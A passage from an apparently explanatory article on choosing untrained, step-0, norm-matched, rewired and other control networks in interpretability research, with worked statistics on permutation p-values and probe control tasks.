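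Dong and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to ordinary training, in which they trained everything except the query and key matrices. The model formed a recognisable induction head and reached 97.0% on a recall task, compared with 100% for a fully trained model. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was about 22, compared with 16 for the fully trained model. When they replaced the heads with fixed random attention patterns that ignore the input, recall fell to 11.2%. The frozen heads succeeded because their attention still depended on what the trained parts added to the residual stream.

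Training leaves the query and key weights of such a head unchanged, but a researcher who measured its prefix matching would conclude that training had produced an induction head. Both observations are correct, and describing the head's attention weights as unlocked accounts for both.

Zhong and Andreas leave open whether fully trained models develop these mechanisms gradually or arrive at entirely different ones, so none of this shows that ordinary training merely unlocks what is already present at initialisation.

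### Putting the starting weights back

A researcher can test whether a trained component is replaceable by returning it to its starting weights. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, did this with whole layers of image classifiers. They saved the weights before the first update, trained the network, and either reset one layer to its saved weights or redrew its weights at random from the initialisation distribution. They then measured the error on test images without retraining.

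In a network with three hidden layers trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, replacing any layer's weights with new random ones reduced accuracy to chance. Resetting the first layer to its initial random weights also did great damage, but resetting any one of the others had almost no effect, probably because the rest of the network had adapted to those initial weights during training. Zhang and colleagues call a layer "ambient" if the network still works after that layer is reset, and "critical" if it does not. The journal version (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2022) uses "robust" instead of "ambient".

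In VGG networks, a family of deeper image classifiers, the critical layers were again near the input. ResNets have blocks of layers that add their output to a running vector, much as transformer layers add to the residual stream. Their critical layers were spread through the network, and many blocks could be redrawn as well as reset with little effect on performance. The table gives test errors in percent for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and the harder ImageNet. It leaves out the first block of each stage because these blocks tend to be critical. The "one block reset" column is an average over the remaining blocks, and the last two columns are for networks trained with all the remaining blocks frozen or removed.

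| Network | Unchanged | One block reset | Blocks frozen from the start | Blocks removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| ResNet152, CIFAR-10 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 34.7 | 38.5 | 44.4 | 41.5 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 31.7 | 32.4 | 35.8 | 41.5 |

A single block of the deepest network can be reset with almost no loss in performance, but only while most of the other blocks keep their trained weights. When Zhang and colleagues reset all the individually harmless layers together, performance usually collapsed, so training those layers was not pointless. By choosing carefully, however, they could reset about half the layers at once.

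Freezing the blocks from the start did much less harm than resetting them all after training, presumably because the other layers could adapt during training. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes a similar effect in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song immediately, but the bird recovers its song after permanent damage to the same region. The effect of an intervention depends partly on how the rest of the system responds, so if resetting a layer harms performance, that doesn't prove the layer had to change during training.

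A harmless reset can also be uninformative if the layer's weights barely changed during training. Zhang and colleagues say that this was often true of ambient layers, but in the MNIST network they found no obvious relation between how far a layer's weights had moved and how much resetting it reduced performance. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) similarly reports that the later layers of Zhang and colleagues' convolutional networks changed a lot but could still be reset without much harm.

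For language models, the closest experiments delete layers instead of resetting them. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Pythia models tolerate the loss of a middle layer but not of the first. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) classed 10 layers of a 30-layer model as redundant and 8 as critical. Deletion shows whether a network can work without a layer, but not whether it can work with the layer's starting weights. In the ImageNet results for ResNet152, random frozen blocks gave a clearly lower error than no blocks at all, so the random weights were useful.

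All these experiments measure the accuracy of the whole network. If the task doesn't need a feature, resetting the layer that contains it could destroy the feature without affecting accuracy. A layer that can be reset without lowering accuracy may therefore still contain features that training created.

### A lucky draw

The random starting weights of a two-layer transformer could contain a working induction circuit, though nobody should expect to see this happen. In a model of width 1,024, a head with queries and keys of 64 numbers has 262,144 weights. A random draw has a 1 in 2^262,144 chance of matching even the signs of a given trained head's weights. Many other settings of the weights would also work, so the chance of drawing a working circuit is higher, but the argument only requires that such a draw be possible.

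A second network could start from ordinary random weights and reach exactly the same weights as the lucky one through training. The two networks would have the same attention patterns and prefix-matching scores, and ablating a head would have the same effect in both. No measurement of their present state could tell them apart, yet training would have produced the induction head only in the second. Calling a component learned is therefore a claim about the network's history, which cannot be determined from its present weights alone.

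The weights are still evidence about that history. A working induction head is so unlikely in a random draw that anyone who finds one can be confident that training was involved. But this inference also relies on knowing how programs initialise networks, which the weights don't show. It is much weaker for simple components. For example, a preference for one output token is common in untrained transformers, so finding one in a trained model is little evidence of where it came from.

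Suppose next that the lucky network is trained and its induction head survives. A researcher compares it with an untrained control that has a new seed, finds no such head in the control, and concludes that training produced it. The conclusion is false, even though the comparison was done correctly. The step-0 checkpoint would have shown that the head was there before training. Training may still have helped preserve the head, because updates on text without repetition might have erased it, but that is different from producing it.

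### Does the history matter?

Many interpretability researchers could reply that they care about what a component does now. *Mechanistic?* (2024) defines mechanistic interpretability in the narrow technical sense as the search for causal mechanisms that explain how a network turns inputs into outputs. Sharkey and colleagues describe a component's functional role by what activates it and what happens afterwards. Neither account mentions training, so the head in the lucky network would be an induction head under both.

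*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), by contrast, calls induction heads "a mechanism learned by regular attention heads during standard training". Read strictly, this would exclude a head that happened to work as an induction head at initialisation. The functional definition is preferable here because it leaves open whether training produced a given induction head. If the definition required the head to be learned, researchers would have to know a head's history before calling it an induction head, and no experiment could find one that training had not produced.

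The functional view is also right for many practical purposes. Someone who wants to predict what a network will do, or to disable one of its abilities, can work with the present weights. A component's origin matters more for predicting what other networks will contain. A component supplied by the architecture should appear in every network of that design, while one that depends on the training data may disappear when the data change.

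*Position* (2026) argues that most mechanistic interpretability neglects these causes. Researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 Small typically don't know whether it also exists in a larger model or one trained with another seed. In one of the paper's examples, neurons that respond to a single class of image looked like a promising route to interpretability until later work found that they were left over from early training. Ablation would have shown that these neurons were unimportant without any study of their history, as a defender of the functional view could point out, but it would not have explained why the network had them.

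### Choosing a control for the claim

To claim that training created a component, a researcher needs to score the same head or neuron in the step-0 checkpoint. Untrained controls with other seeds help establish what counts as a chance score, but they cannot rule out that this network had an unusual initialisation.

The step-0 checkpoint is also the control for a claim that training strengthened a component, since a new seed gives only the typical starting level. Comparing the component's scores at step 0 and after training isn't enough to show that its early advantage caused the final result. To test that, the researcher has to vary the starting weights and train again, as Musat and colleagues did.

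An ordinary untrained control will miss a component that becomes useful only when the rest of the network is trained, because everything around it is untrained too. A better control is a network trained with that component frozen from the start. A second check is then needed to show that the frozen component contributes, since the trained parts might be enough without it. Dong and colleagues did this with fixed attention patterns. Recall collapsed, so the random heads' response to their input was essential.

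To test whether a component is replaceable, researchers should reset it to its initial weights and leave the rest of the trained network unchanged. Repeating the test with newly drawn random weights shows whether any random weights would work or only the initial ones. Researchers should measure the property in question as well as overall accuracy in both tests.

Three of these four claims therefore depend on the model's initial weights, which many developers don't publish. Without those weights, researchers have to use untrained controls initialised with new seeds, and can say only how unlikely it is that a random initialisation would have contained the component.

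## Kinds of control model and what each holds fixed

The third premise of the argument for an untrained control is that the control differs from the trained network only in what training put into the weights. The step-0 checkpoint meets this condition exactly, because it differs from the trained network only by the training updates. Other controls also change something else, or remove only part of what training did. Researchers still need them when the step-0 checkpoint is unavailable. They also need them because training changes so much at once that a trained network can beat its step-0 checkpoint for uninteresting reasons.

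| Control | What it keeps | What it removes | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-0 checkpoint | Architecture and this network's own starting weights | Every update | Did training raise the score in this network? |
| Untrained network with a new seed | Architecture and the method of drawing weights | Every update and this network's own starting weights | What do networks of this design score before training? |
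| Norm-matched control | Mean and variance of each trained matrix | The arrangement of the weights | Would any weights of this size do? |
| Embedding-preserving control | Trained token embeddings | What the layers learned | Do the trained layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| One block redrawn | Trained weights everywhere else | What one block learned | Does the result depend on that block's weights? |
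| Random rotation of activations | Distances, angles and everything a linear probe can read | The link between coordinates and neurons | Are the neurons special, or would any directions do? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Everything learned up to that step | Later updates | Did later training add the component? |
| Network trained on other data | Architecture and training procedure | What only the original data could teach | Does the component depend on the data? |
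| Model before fine-tuning | Everything learned in earlier training | The fine-tuning updates | Did fine-tuning add the component? |
| Rewired readout | Every weight's value and each layer's own statistics | Which hidden unit feeds which output | Does the analysis respond to how the layers connect? |

### Controls that keep part of the trained network

Heap and colleagues built norm-matched controls by replacing every weight matrix of a trained Pythia model with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In a second version, they kept the trained embeddings and output matrix. If a probe does as well on this embedding-preserving control as on the trained model, the trained embeddings were probably enough without the trained layers.

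Heap and colleagues also ran a control that kept the trained weights but gave each occurrence of a token a fresh random vector as its embedding, so the word "river" had a different embedding each time it appeared. The automatic interpretability test should then score at chance, and it came close. This control checks the analysis itself, since any clear features found in these activations would be artefacts of the analysis.

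A control with one redrawn block can mislead when the rest of the network has adapted to the old weights. This is probably why some layers in the networks that Zhang and colleagues studied tolerated being reset but not redrawn. A failure after redrawing therefore doesn't show that training had to change the block's weights. Some residual blocks tolerated both, perhaps because the vector that bypasses the block matters more than what the block adds.

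Rotating the activations tests whether individual neurons are more interpretable than other directions. The control multiplies every activation vector by the same random orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths and angles. A linear probe can still recover the same information, but each coordinate is now a mixture of many neurons. If the rotated coordinates look as interpretable as the neurons did, the neurons were not special. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of how networks pack many features into few dimensions, describes a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on the language model BERT. Annotators looked for a pattern in the sentences that most activated each coordinate or random direction. They found one for 80% of 25 coordinates and 82% of 33 random directions, compared with 14% of 29 random sets of sentences. The sentences did share patterns, but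 this was not evidence that BERT used those coordinates to represent them.

Neurons can also pass this kind of test. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) measured how specialised individual neurons were in small networks, then repeated the measurement after randomising the orientation of the neurons' weights while keeping their overall size fixed. On average, at most 0.000025% of the active neurons in this control reached the stricter threshold, far fewer than in the trained networks.

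A rotated network still contains everything that training produced, so a component that is still present after rotation may well be learned. The control is also irrelevant to SAE features, because an SAE finds directions and would find the rotated ones.

Researchers who use partly trained checkpoints or networks with other seeds as controls must choose which checkpoint or which components to compare. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) followed previous-token attention in Pythia models trained with different seeds. In every seed, it appeared between roughly steps 512 and 2,000, but the heads responsible were in different places. A checkpoint from before step 512 could therefore serve as a control for previous-token heads, while one from step 5,000 would already contain them. Comparing the fifth head of layer three across two seeds tells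 us very little, because heads in the same position need not do the same job. Researchers who use new seeds have to compare the best head in each network, or all the heads together.

### Why an untrained head cannot look specialised

The step-0 checkpoint is a weak control for claims about attention patterns because its weights are so small that each head spreads its attention almost evenly over the tokens it can see.

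In a model of width *d*, each entry of a query is a sum of *d* products, each a weight times an input entry. If normalisation has given the entries of each input vector a variance of 1, and the weights are independent with standard deviation *s*, then each query entry has variance *s*²*d*, and so does each key entry. The dot product of a query and a key with *k* entries each has a standard deviation of *s*²*d*√*k*. Standard attention divides it by √*k*, so the results, called attention logits, have a standard deviation of *s*²*d* regardless of the size of the head.

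GPT-2 small has a width of 768 and starting weights with *s* = 0.02, so its attention logits start with a standard deviation of about 0.31. Each head turns logits into attention weights by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. A token whose logit is one standard deviation above average therefore gets e^0.31, or about 1.4, times the attention of an average token. Among 50 tokens, the one with the most attention typically receives about 4%, compared with an even share of 2%, so no head in such a network can look specialised.

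Tripling *s* to 0.06 multiplies the standard deviation of the scores by nine, to about 2.8. A token scoring one standard deviation above average now receives about 16 times the attention of an average token, and the highest-scoring of 50 tokens typically receives more than 40% of the total. The head attends sharply, but its choice of token is an arbitrary result of the random draw.

Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, calculated when this change happens. In the limit of very long sequences, attention switches from almost uniform to saturated at a critical spread of the logits. For unrelated, normalised token vectors, their formula gives a critical spread of √(2 ln *T*) for a sequence of *T* tokens, or about 2.8 for 50 tokens and 3.7 for 1,024. The change is more gradual at realistic lengths. They also trained a 60-layer model from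 several starting points, and it failed to learn when it started in the saturated regime. Researchers study networks that trained successfully, so the step-0 checkpoints of those networks will usually have nearly uniform attention. Earlier theory assumed this. For example, *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022) assumed exactly uniform attention at initialisation to keep its calculations manageable.

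In a study of induction heads, for example, the trained head might have a prefix-matching score of 0.6 and the best head at step 0 a score of 0.02. This shows that training raised the score. But any head with a clear preference would differ from the step-0 heads, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether sharp attention alone could produce a high score. An untrained control with larger weights can test this, because its heads attend sharply to arbitrary tokens. If none of them scores well on prefix matching, sharp attention is not enough. If the study had instead measured how much attention a head gives to the token it attends to most, the larger weights would produce high scores without any training on text.

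One way to give a random control larger weights is to match their norms to those of the trained model. Heap and colleagues suggest that differences in weight size may explain why their norm-matched controls came closer to the trained models than the step-0 checkpoints did on some measures.

Two matrices whose entries have equal variance can still differ in how far they stretch vectors. A square matrix of width 768 with independent entries of standard deviation *s* can stretch a vector by a factor of at most about 55*s*. A matrix with entries of the same overall size that acts on only one direction stretches vectors along that direction by 768*s*, about 14 times as much. Trained matrices are not that extreme, but they do favour some directions. A trained head can therefore attend far more sharply than its norm-matched counterpart, and part of an apparent difference in function may still be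 a difference in scale.

### Random layers and Gemma layers

*Borrowed Geometry* shows how hard it can be to build a random control for a modern model. The experiments described earlier used six frozen layers from the middle of Gemma 4 31B, a language model pretrained on text. Small trainable parts before and after these layers learned tasks on strings of bits. The control was a frozen random transformer with the same number of layers, width and number of heads. The table gives the percentage of wrong bits on strings of length 30, where guessing gives 50.

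| Task | Random layers, two seeds | Gemma layers |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the string | 28.3 and 30.8 | 18.1 |
| Binary addition | 38.0 and 37.9 | 20.9 |
| Rule 90, which computes each new bit from its two neighbours | 47.4 and 49.3 | 25.2 |

On Rule 90, the gap was much larger at length 20, the edge of the training range. The Gemma layers got 0.02% of the bits wrong, and the random layers got 46% and 49% wrong.

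The random layers used GPT-2's design instead of Gemma's and had about 2.1 billion weights instead of 2.9 billion, so the comparison changes the architecture as well as the training. *Borrowed Geometry* also tried giving Gemma's own architecture random weights, but Gemma does not divide its dot products by √*k*, where *k* is the number of entries in each query. Most heads in these layers have *k* = 168, so leaving out the division makes the logits about 13 times as large. With random weights, nearly all of a head's attention then lands on one arbitrary token.

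For this reason, *Borrowed Geometry* rejects the random Gemma layers as a test of the architecture alone. Yet on Rule 90, the random Gemma layers got fewer bits wrong than the GPT-2-style control on shorter strings, with 28% wrong at length 10 compared with 42% and 46%. At length 30, all the random layers were close to guessing. So the apparent benefit of pretraining depends on which random network a researcher chooses, at least on the shorter strings.

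On a simulated robot task with two cubes, both kinds of control failed. A single pretrained Gemma layer averaged 60% success over three seeds, although one seed collapsed to zero. The same layer with random weights reached 0.9%, and a GPT-2-style random layer, tried with one seed, never succeeded. Overly sharp random attention could explain the first control's failure but not the second's. Pretraining gave the Gemma layer something useful on this task.

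These results don't show that the layers needed pretraining on text in particular. A small transformer trained from scratch on the copying task got 6.8% of the bits wrong at length 30, a much lower error rate than the Gemma layers had. But on associative recall it got 43% wrong, compared with 5% for the Gemma layers. To find out whether text matters, a researcher would have to pretrain the same architecture on data other than text.

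### English, code and random weights

*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026) makes this kind of comparison. Language models' activations can predict brain activity in people reading or listening to sentences, and so, to some extent, can the activations of models trained on computer code. One explanation is that code teaches a model abstract structure that language shares. Parra trained 25 models with GPT-2 small's architecture, five seeds on each of five datasets: simple English stories, Python, C functions, and the same C functions as assembly language and as machine code. Three models with random weights served as untrained controls. For each model, Parra fitted a regression to predict brain measurements from the activations. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual measurements on held-out data, averaged over the model's 12 layers.

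| Brain dataset | Random weights | Trained on code | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira (243 sentences) | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Tuckute (1,000 sentences) | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Blank (spoken stories) | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Fedorenko (sentences read word by word) | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

Comparison with the random models suggests that most of the code models' score comes from the architecture, the tokenizer and the fitted regression. Without that comparison, the score would look like evidence that code teaches something brain-like. The code models are just as necessary as a control. If Parra had compared only English-trained and random models, the gain on the Pereira sentences might have come from any training that enlarged the weights and sharpened the attention. The code models went through the same training procedure and gained almost nothing, so the English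 data matter.

The English models beat the code models by 0.053 on the Pereira sentences, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.046 to 0.060. They beat the random models by a similar amount, 0.057, but the interval ran from 0.022 to 0.092, and the difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests. The study had only three random models, too few to estimate their average precisely, so it also can't rule out a benefit from code training. The estimated gain from code over the random models was 0.004, but the interval extended to 0.040, which would be most of the gain from English.

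Changing the training data also changed how much repetition the models saw. Every model had the same maximum number of updates, but the datasets differed in size, so the models went through the Python files 6.8 times and saw only about a third of the assembly. Nearly two-thirds of the Python files were also exact duplicates. The English models' higher scores did not depend on having seen the content words in the test sentences. Parra replaced every content word in the English stories with an invented word, always using the same one for the same original. Models trained on these stories scored 0.115 on the Pereira sentences, compared with 0.107 for models trained on the unaltered stories.

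Parra also built hybrids by moving trained layers from an English model into code models. With all 12 English layers on top of a code model's own embeddings, scores stayed near 0.07 for three of the code models and fell to −0.01 for the assembly model. When the English embeddings were moved too, four English layers were enough to reach the English model's 0.114. The English layers in the first hybrids were fully trained, but they failed because their inputs were unlike those they had been trained on. A redrawn block can cause the same problem for the trained layers after it.

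A network trained on other data is a good control only for components that depend on the particular training data. Induction heads form in models trained on different text, so both models in such a comparison would have them. This would not show that the heads form without training.

### Claims about fine-tuning

Developers usually pretrain a base language model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it to hold conversations, reason at length or accept audio. When a researcher claims that fine-tuning created a component, the base model is the right control, because it is the step-0 checkpoint of the fine-tuning run. A network with random weights lacks nearly everything that pretraining produced, so using it as the control would make almost any component of the fine-tuned model seem to have been created by fine-tuning.

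Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, gives an example with three models that accept audio. Das gave each model audio of six people speaking in turn and asked it to describe what one of them talked about. The models rarely described the right speaker, but Das could make them do so by forcing a hundred attention heads to attend to that speaker's segment. To find out where those heads came from, Das ranked the heads of a text-only model on a written version of the task, then steered the heads at the top-ranked positions in the audio model. In two cases the text-only model was the one the audio model had been built from, and in the third it was a close relative. Steering these heads, which were chosen without any audio, made the three models describe the chosen speaker in 95%, 85% and 81% of trials. Of the 100 heads chosen this way for each model, 66 to 74 were also among the 100 chosen using audio,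 compared with about 20 expected by chance.

An untrained audio model would lack these heads, so a researcher using it as the control might have credited them to audio training. In Ultravox, one of the three models, the developers froze the language model while adding audio, so audio training cannot have changed those heads.

The method of comparison can also create a false difference. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models, with a separate direction in each model for every entry. Researchers have taken a feature to be new in the fine-tuned model if its direction in the base model has almost zero length. However, the usual training penalty on long directions can shrink a weak but real base direction to nothing, and the crosscoder may also represent the same feature in the base model through a combination of other entries. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts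 in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) tested for these errors in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B by measuring how well each supposedly new feature explained the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model failed this check. A crosscoder with a different method of enforcing sparsity largely avoided the problem and still found features specific to the chat model, including several related to refusing requests.

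The two models being compared also need the same inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) looked for heads that emerge when developers train a model to reason. It traced a circuit before and after this training and called a head emergent if it appeared only in the later circuit. But it traced each circuit on text in that model's own style of answering, with the other model's style as the contrast. A head could therefore enter the later circuit because the text had changed, or because it had been just below the cutoff in the earlier circuit, since the method keeps only the highest-scoring connections. Disabling the emergent heads lowered one model's score on a mathematics exam from 30.0% to 26.6% but raised a larger model's from 40.0% to 53.3%. A stronger test would give both models identical text and compare each head's score before and after training, without a cutoff.

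### Changing the wiring and nothing else

In *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?*, Kumar and Najan (2026) devised a control that keeps much more of the trained network than norm matching does. Large language models can sometimes predict the outputs of a small neural network from a printout of its weights. They might be working through the computation or recognising statistical regularities that trained weights tend to have. An untrained network does little to separate these explanations, because random weights look different from trained ones. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of ten untrained networks, and the model identified all ten as untrained.

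The rewiring control permutes the columns of the last weight matrix (the readout), so each hidden unit gets another unit's outgoing weights. For example, in a network with two hidden units and two outputs, suppose unit 1 adds twice its activation to output A, and unit 2 adds its activation to output B. If the activations are 3 and 1, A is 6 and B is 1, so A is larger. After the two columns are swapped, unit 1 adds 3 to B and unit 2 adds 2 to A, so B is larger.

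Multiplying the readout by a permutation matrix preserves its singular values (the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions), its overall norm and the full list of its entries. All the other layers stay the same. If the same permutation also reordered the hidden units' incoming weights, the two changes would cancel and the function would stay the same. Kundu used that version as a control, and it tests only whether the reader is consistent. Kumar and Najan deliberately leave the incoming weights unchanged.

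They then asked when this control can distinguish computation from recognition, and found that it often can't. In one test, a model labelled GPT-6.1 Sol predicted the outputs of 24 tiny networks perfectly, both before and after rewiring, and scored 29% with the weights withheld. But predictions from the preserved statistics were no better than guessing on the original networks, so the test had no plausible shortcut to rule out. For a set of 60 image classifiers, the statistics did help to predict accuracy, but swapping two random columns changed accuracy in much the same way as the chosen rewiring, so a reader could have predicted the new accuracy without following the particular change.

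Kumar and Najan therefore deliberately built networks with a shortcut, a simple rule that ignored the wiring but predicted about 95% of the original outputs. After the rewiring, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B gave the new answer on 91% of the inputs where the answer had changed, and the old answer on 1%. In a preregistered repeat with new networks, it gave the new answer on 88% of such inputs and never gave the old one. Its answers followed the rewired function rather than the shortcut, but these results don't show how the model arrived at them.

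Among claims about components, rewiring the readout can test only those about how a component affects the output. It doesn't alter the hidden activations, so a neuron that responds to faces will respond exactly as before, and a score computed from those activations won't change, whether or not training produced the neuron. But an analysis that claims to trace how the neuron affects the output should reach a different conclusion about the rewired network. If it doesn't, the analysis depends on something other than the connections.

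### Can any control change only one thing?

Even rewiring changes more than it appears to. In the tiny networks, hidden units with large incoming weights also tended to have large readout weights. The permutation disturbed this match in 19 of 24 cases, which a reader could detect without computing anything. A critic might conclude that premise 3 is never true, since every control differs from the trained network in several ways.

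Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, provide evidence for this worry. They measured how much of the input to each layer of an image classifier a linear decoder could reconstruct from the layer's output. They compared trained layers with random ones, then gave the random layers one property of the trained weights at a time. The score is the share of the input's variance that the decoder recovers. For ResNet50, the average changes relative to random layers were:

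| What the layers received from training | Change in score |
|---|---|
| All the trained weights | −0.003 |
| The directions that the weight matrix acts on (singular vectors) | +0.035 |
| The amounts by which it stretches them (singular values) | −0.021 |
| How often each unit is active | −0.022 |

Training had changed several properties of the layers, but the effects almost cancelled, so a researcher who looked only at the top row would conclude that training had barely affected the layers. Copying the singular vectors raised the score in 11 of the 13 networks tested, while copying the singular values or the activity levels lowered it in all 13. No single property accounted for the difference between trained and random layers in every architecture. Spiridonov and colleagues also point out that changing one property at a time misses interactions between properties.

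The objection is right about most controls, but it applies differently to the step-0 checkpoint. If a researcher claims only that training produced a high score, the number of differences between the two networks doesn't matter, because training caused all of them. The differences do matter if the claim is more specific, such as that a head learned to detect repeated tokens. Larger weights could also explain the score, and the step-0 comparison can't rule that out, while a norm-matched control can at least test it.

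A study needs controls that would score well if a rival explanation were true, even if they differ from the trained model in more than one respect. For the head with a prefix-matching score of 0.6, low scores at step 0 rule out the starting weights as the explanation, and low scores in a norm-matched control make weight size an unlikely one. If a model trained on text with very little repetition also scores low, this suggests that repetition in the data is the cause, provided that the model learned about as well in other respects.

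## Comparing the trained score with a distribution of control scores

The second premise of the argument for an untrained control is that no component of the control scores comparably to the one in the trained network. A control initialised with a different seed would give different scores, so researchers need several controls to see how widely the scores vary, and a rule for deciding when the trained score lies outside that range. They also have to allow for how many components they searched before finding a high score.

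### A dead salmon in a scanner

Brain-imaging researchers ran into the same difficulty. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They tested every voxel (a small cube of the scanned volume) for a difference in signal between the photographs and the rest periods. At a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 of 8,064 voxels passed, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. About eight would be expected to pass by chance, and neighbouring voxels share noise, so false positives tend to cluster. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25.

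The correction was already standard, but many researchers skipped it. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues counted brain-imaging articles from 2008 in five journals and found that between 60% and 75% had used a correction, depending on the journal. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 posters had used one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar artefact in a language model, a copy of BERT with random weights. The experiment ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than guessing.

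But the salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, so its active voxels were noise, whereas a random BERT still carries information about the words in the review. Correcting for the number of tests removes the salmon's active voxels, but the probe would still succeed, and it should also succeed on new reviews. To find out whether training contributed to that success, researchers have to compare the network with other networks.

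### A p-value from control networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a standard test for this comparison. The researcher runs the analysis on the trained network and records the score, then runs the identical analysis on *B* control networks. If *b* of them score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (*b* + 1) / (*B* + 1).

The ones added to the numerator and denominator count the trained network along with the controls. Under the null hypothesis, the trained score comes from the same distribution as the control scores, so the trained network is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all *B* + 1 networks. With 20 controls, it comes first with probability 1/21, or 0.048, which is the lowest p-value the test can give. With 100 controls, the lowest is 1/101, or 0.0099. A trained score just above the best control gives the same p-value as one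 ten times higher.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, showed that leaving the ones out of (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1) makes false positives more common. With 20 controls and a threshold of 0.05, a trained network passes under *b*/*B* if it ranks first or second among the 21 scores, since 1/20 is exactly 0.05. Under the null hypothesis, this happens with probability 2/21, or 9.5%, almost double the intended rate.

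The error is much worse when researchers run many tests. In Phipson and Smyth's example, a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction can remove them, because zero multiplied by the number of tests is still zero. The same would happen with 30,000 SAE features.

The number of controls can also be chosen to make the false-positive rate exactly 5%. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* points out that 19, 99 or 999 random replicates achieve this, so 19 controls are enough for a single test at the usual threshold.

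### Sentiment, grammar and geography

In its revised version, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing experiments, each with 100 controls.

The first experiment looked for sentiment in BERT. At each layer, a linear probe used the average activation to predict whether a film review was positive. The probe was repeatedly trained on nine-tenths of the 1,000 sentences and tested on the rest. Every layer of the pretrained model scored well above chance, but no layer's score could be distinguished from those of the reinitialised models. The gap between the pretrained model and the controls did widen towards the later layers.

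The part-of-speech probes labelled each word in 500 sentences as a noun, verb and so on. Accuracy in the pretrained BERT was highest in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found. Only those layers did significantly better than the controls, and their margin over the controls was much smaller than their margin over always guessing the most common label.

The last experiment examined a well-known claim that language models contain a map of the world. A linear regression probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. Its score was R², the share of the variation in coordinates that it predicts. The embedding-preserving controls kept the pretrained embeddings but had random layers. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer. The pretrained layers did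 slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the control scores.

A difference of 25 standard deviations can be small in absolute terms if the control scores barely vary. If their standard deviation were 0.002, a difference that size would be only 0.05 in R². The p-value gives only the trained network's rank among the controls, and the number of standard deviations depends on how much the controls vary, so researchers should also report the raw difference in scores.

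These experiments show why chance accuracy is the wrong baseline for claims about training. A probe scores at chance when it receives no information about the input. Even an untrained network provides some, so beating chance shows only that the input reached the layer in a form the probe can read. Similarly, an R² of zero is the score for predicting the same average location for every place. Compared with that baseline, Pythia's last layer seems to hold a good deal of geographic information, but most of it was already in the embeddings. The trained layers contributed the amount by which their R² exceeds 0.38. Training also produced the embeddings, so the model did learn some geography, but this experiment gives little reason to credit the layers with most of it.

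### What control tasks test instead

A probe can also score well because the probe itself has learned the task. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each distinct word a random part-of-speech label and used it every time the word appeared. "River" might always be a verb and "the" always a plural noun. Grammar doesn't help with this control task, so a probe can do it only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task its selectivity.

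They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model with two recurrent layers. The table gives accuracies on its first layer, in percent.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP scored only 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task but could memorise nearly all the random labels. Its 97.3% score is therefore weaker evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Dropout, the most popular method for keeping probes simple, did not reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

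Control tasks change the task rather than the network, so they can lead to different conclusions from an untrained control. A highly selective linear probe might do equally well on an untrained network, in which case training is not responsible for its success. An unselective probe might still do much better on the trained network than on any untrained one. Hewitt and Liang present control tasks as a complement to random networks, and a claim about training requires comparing trained and untrained networks even when control tasks are used.

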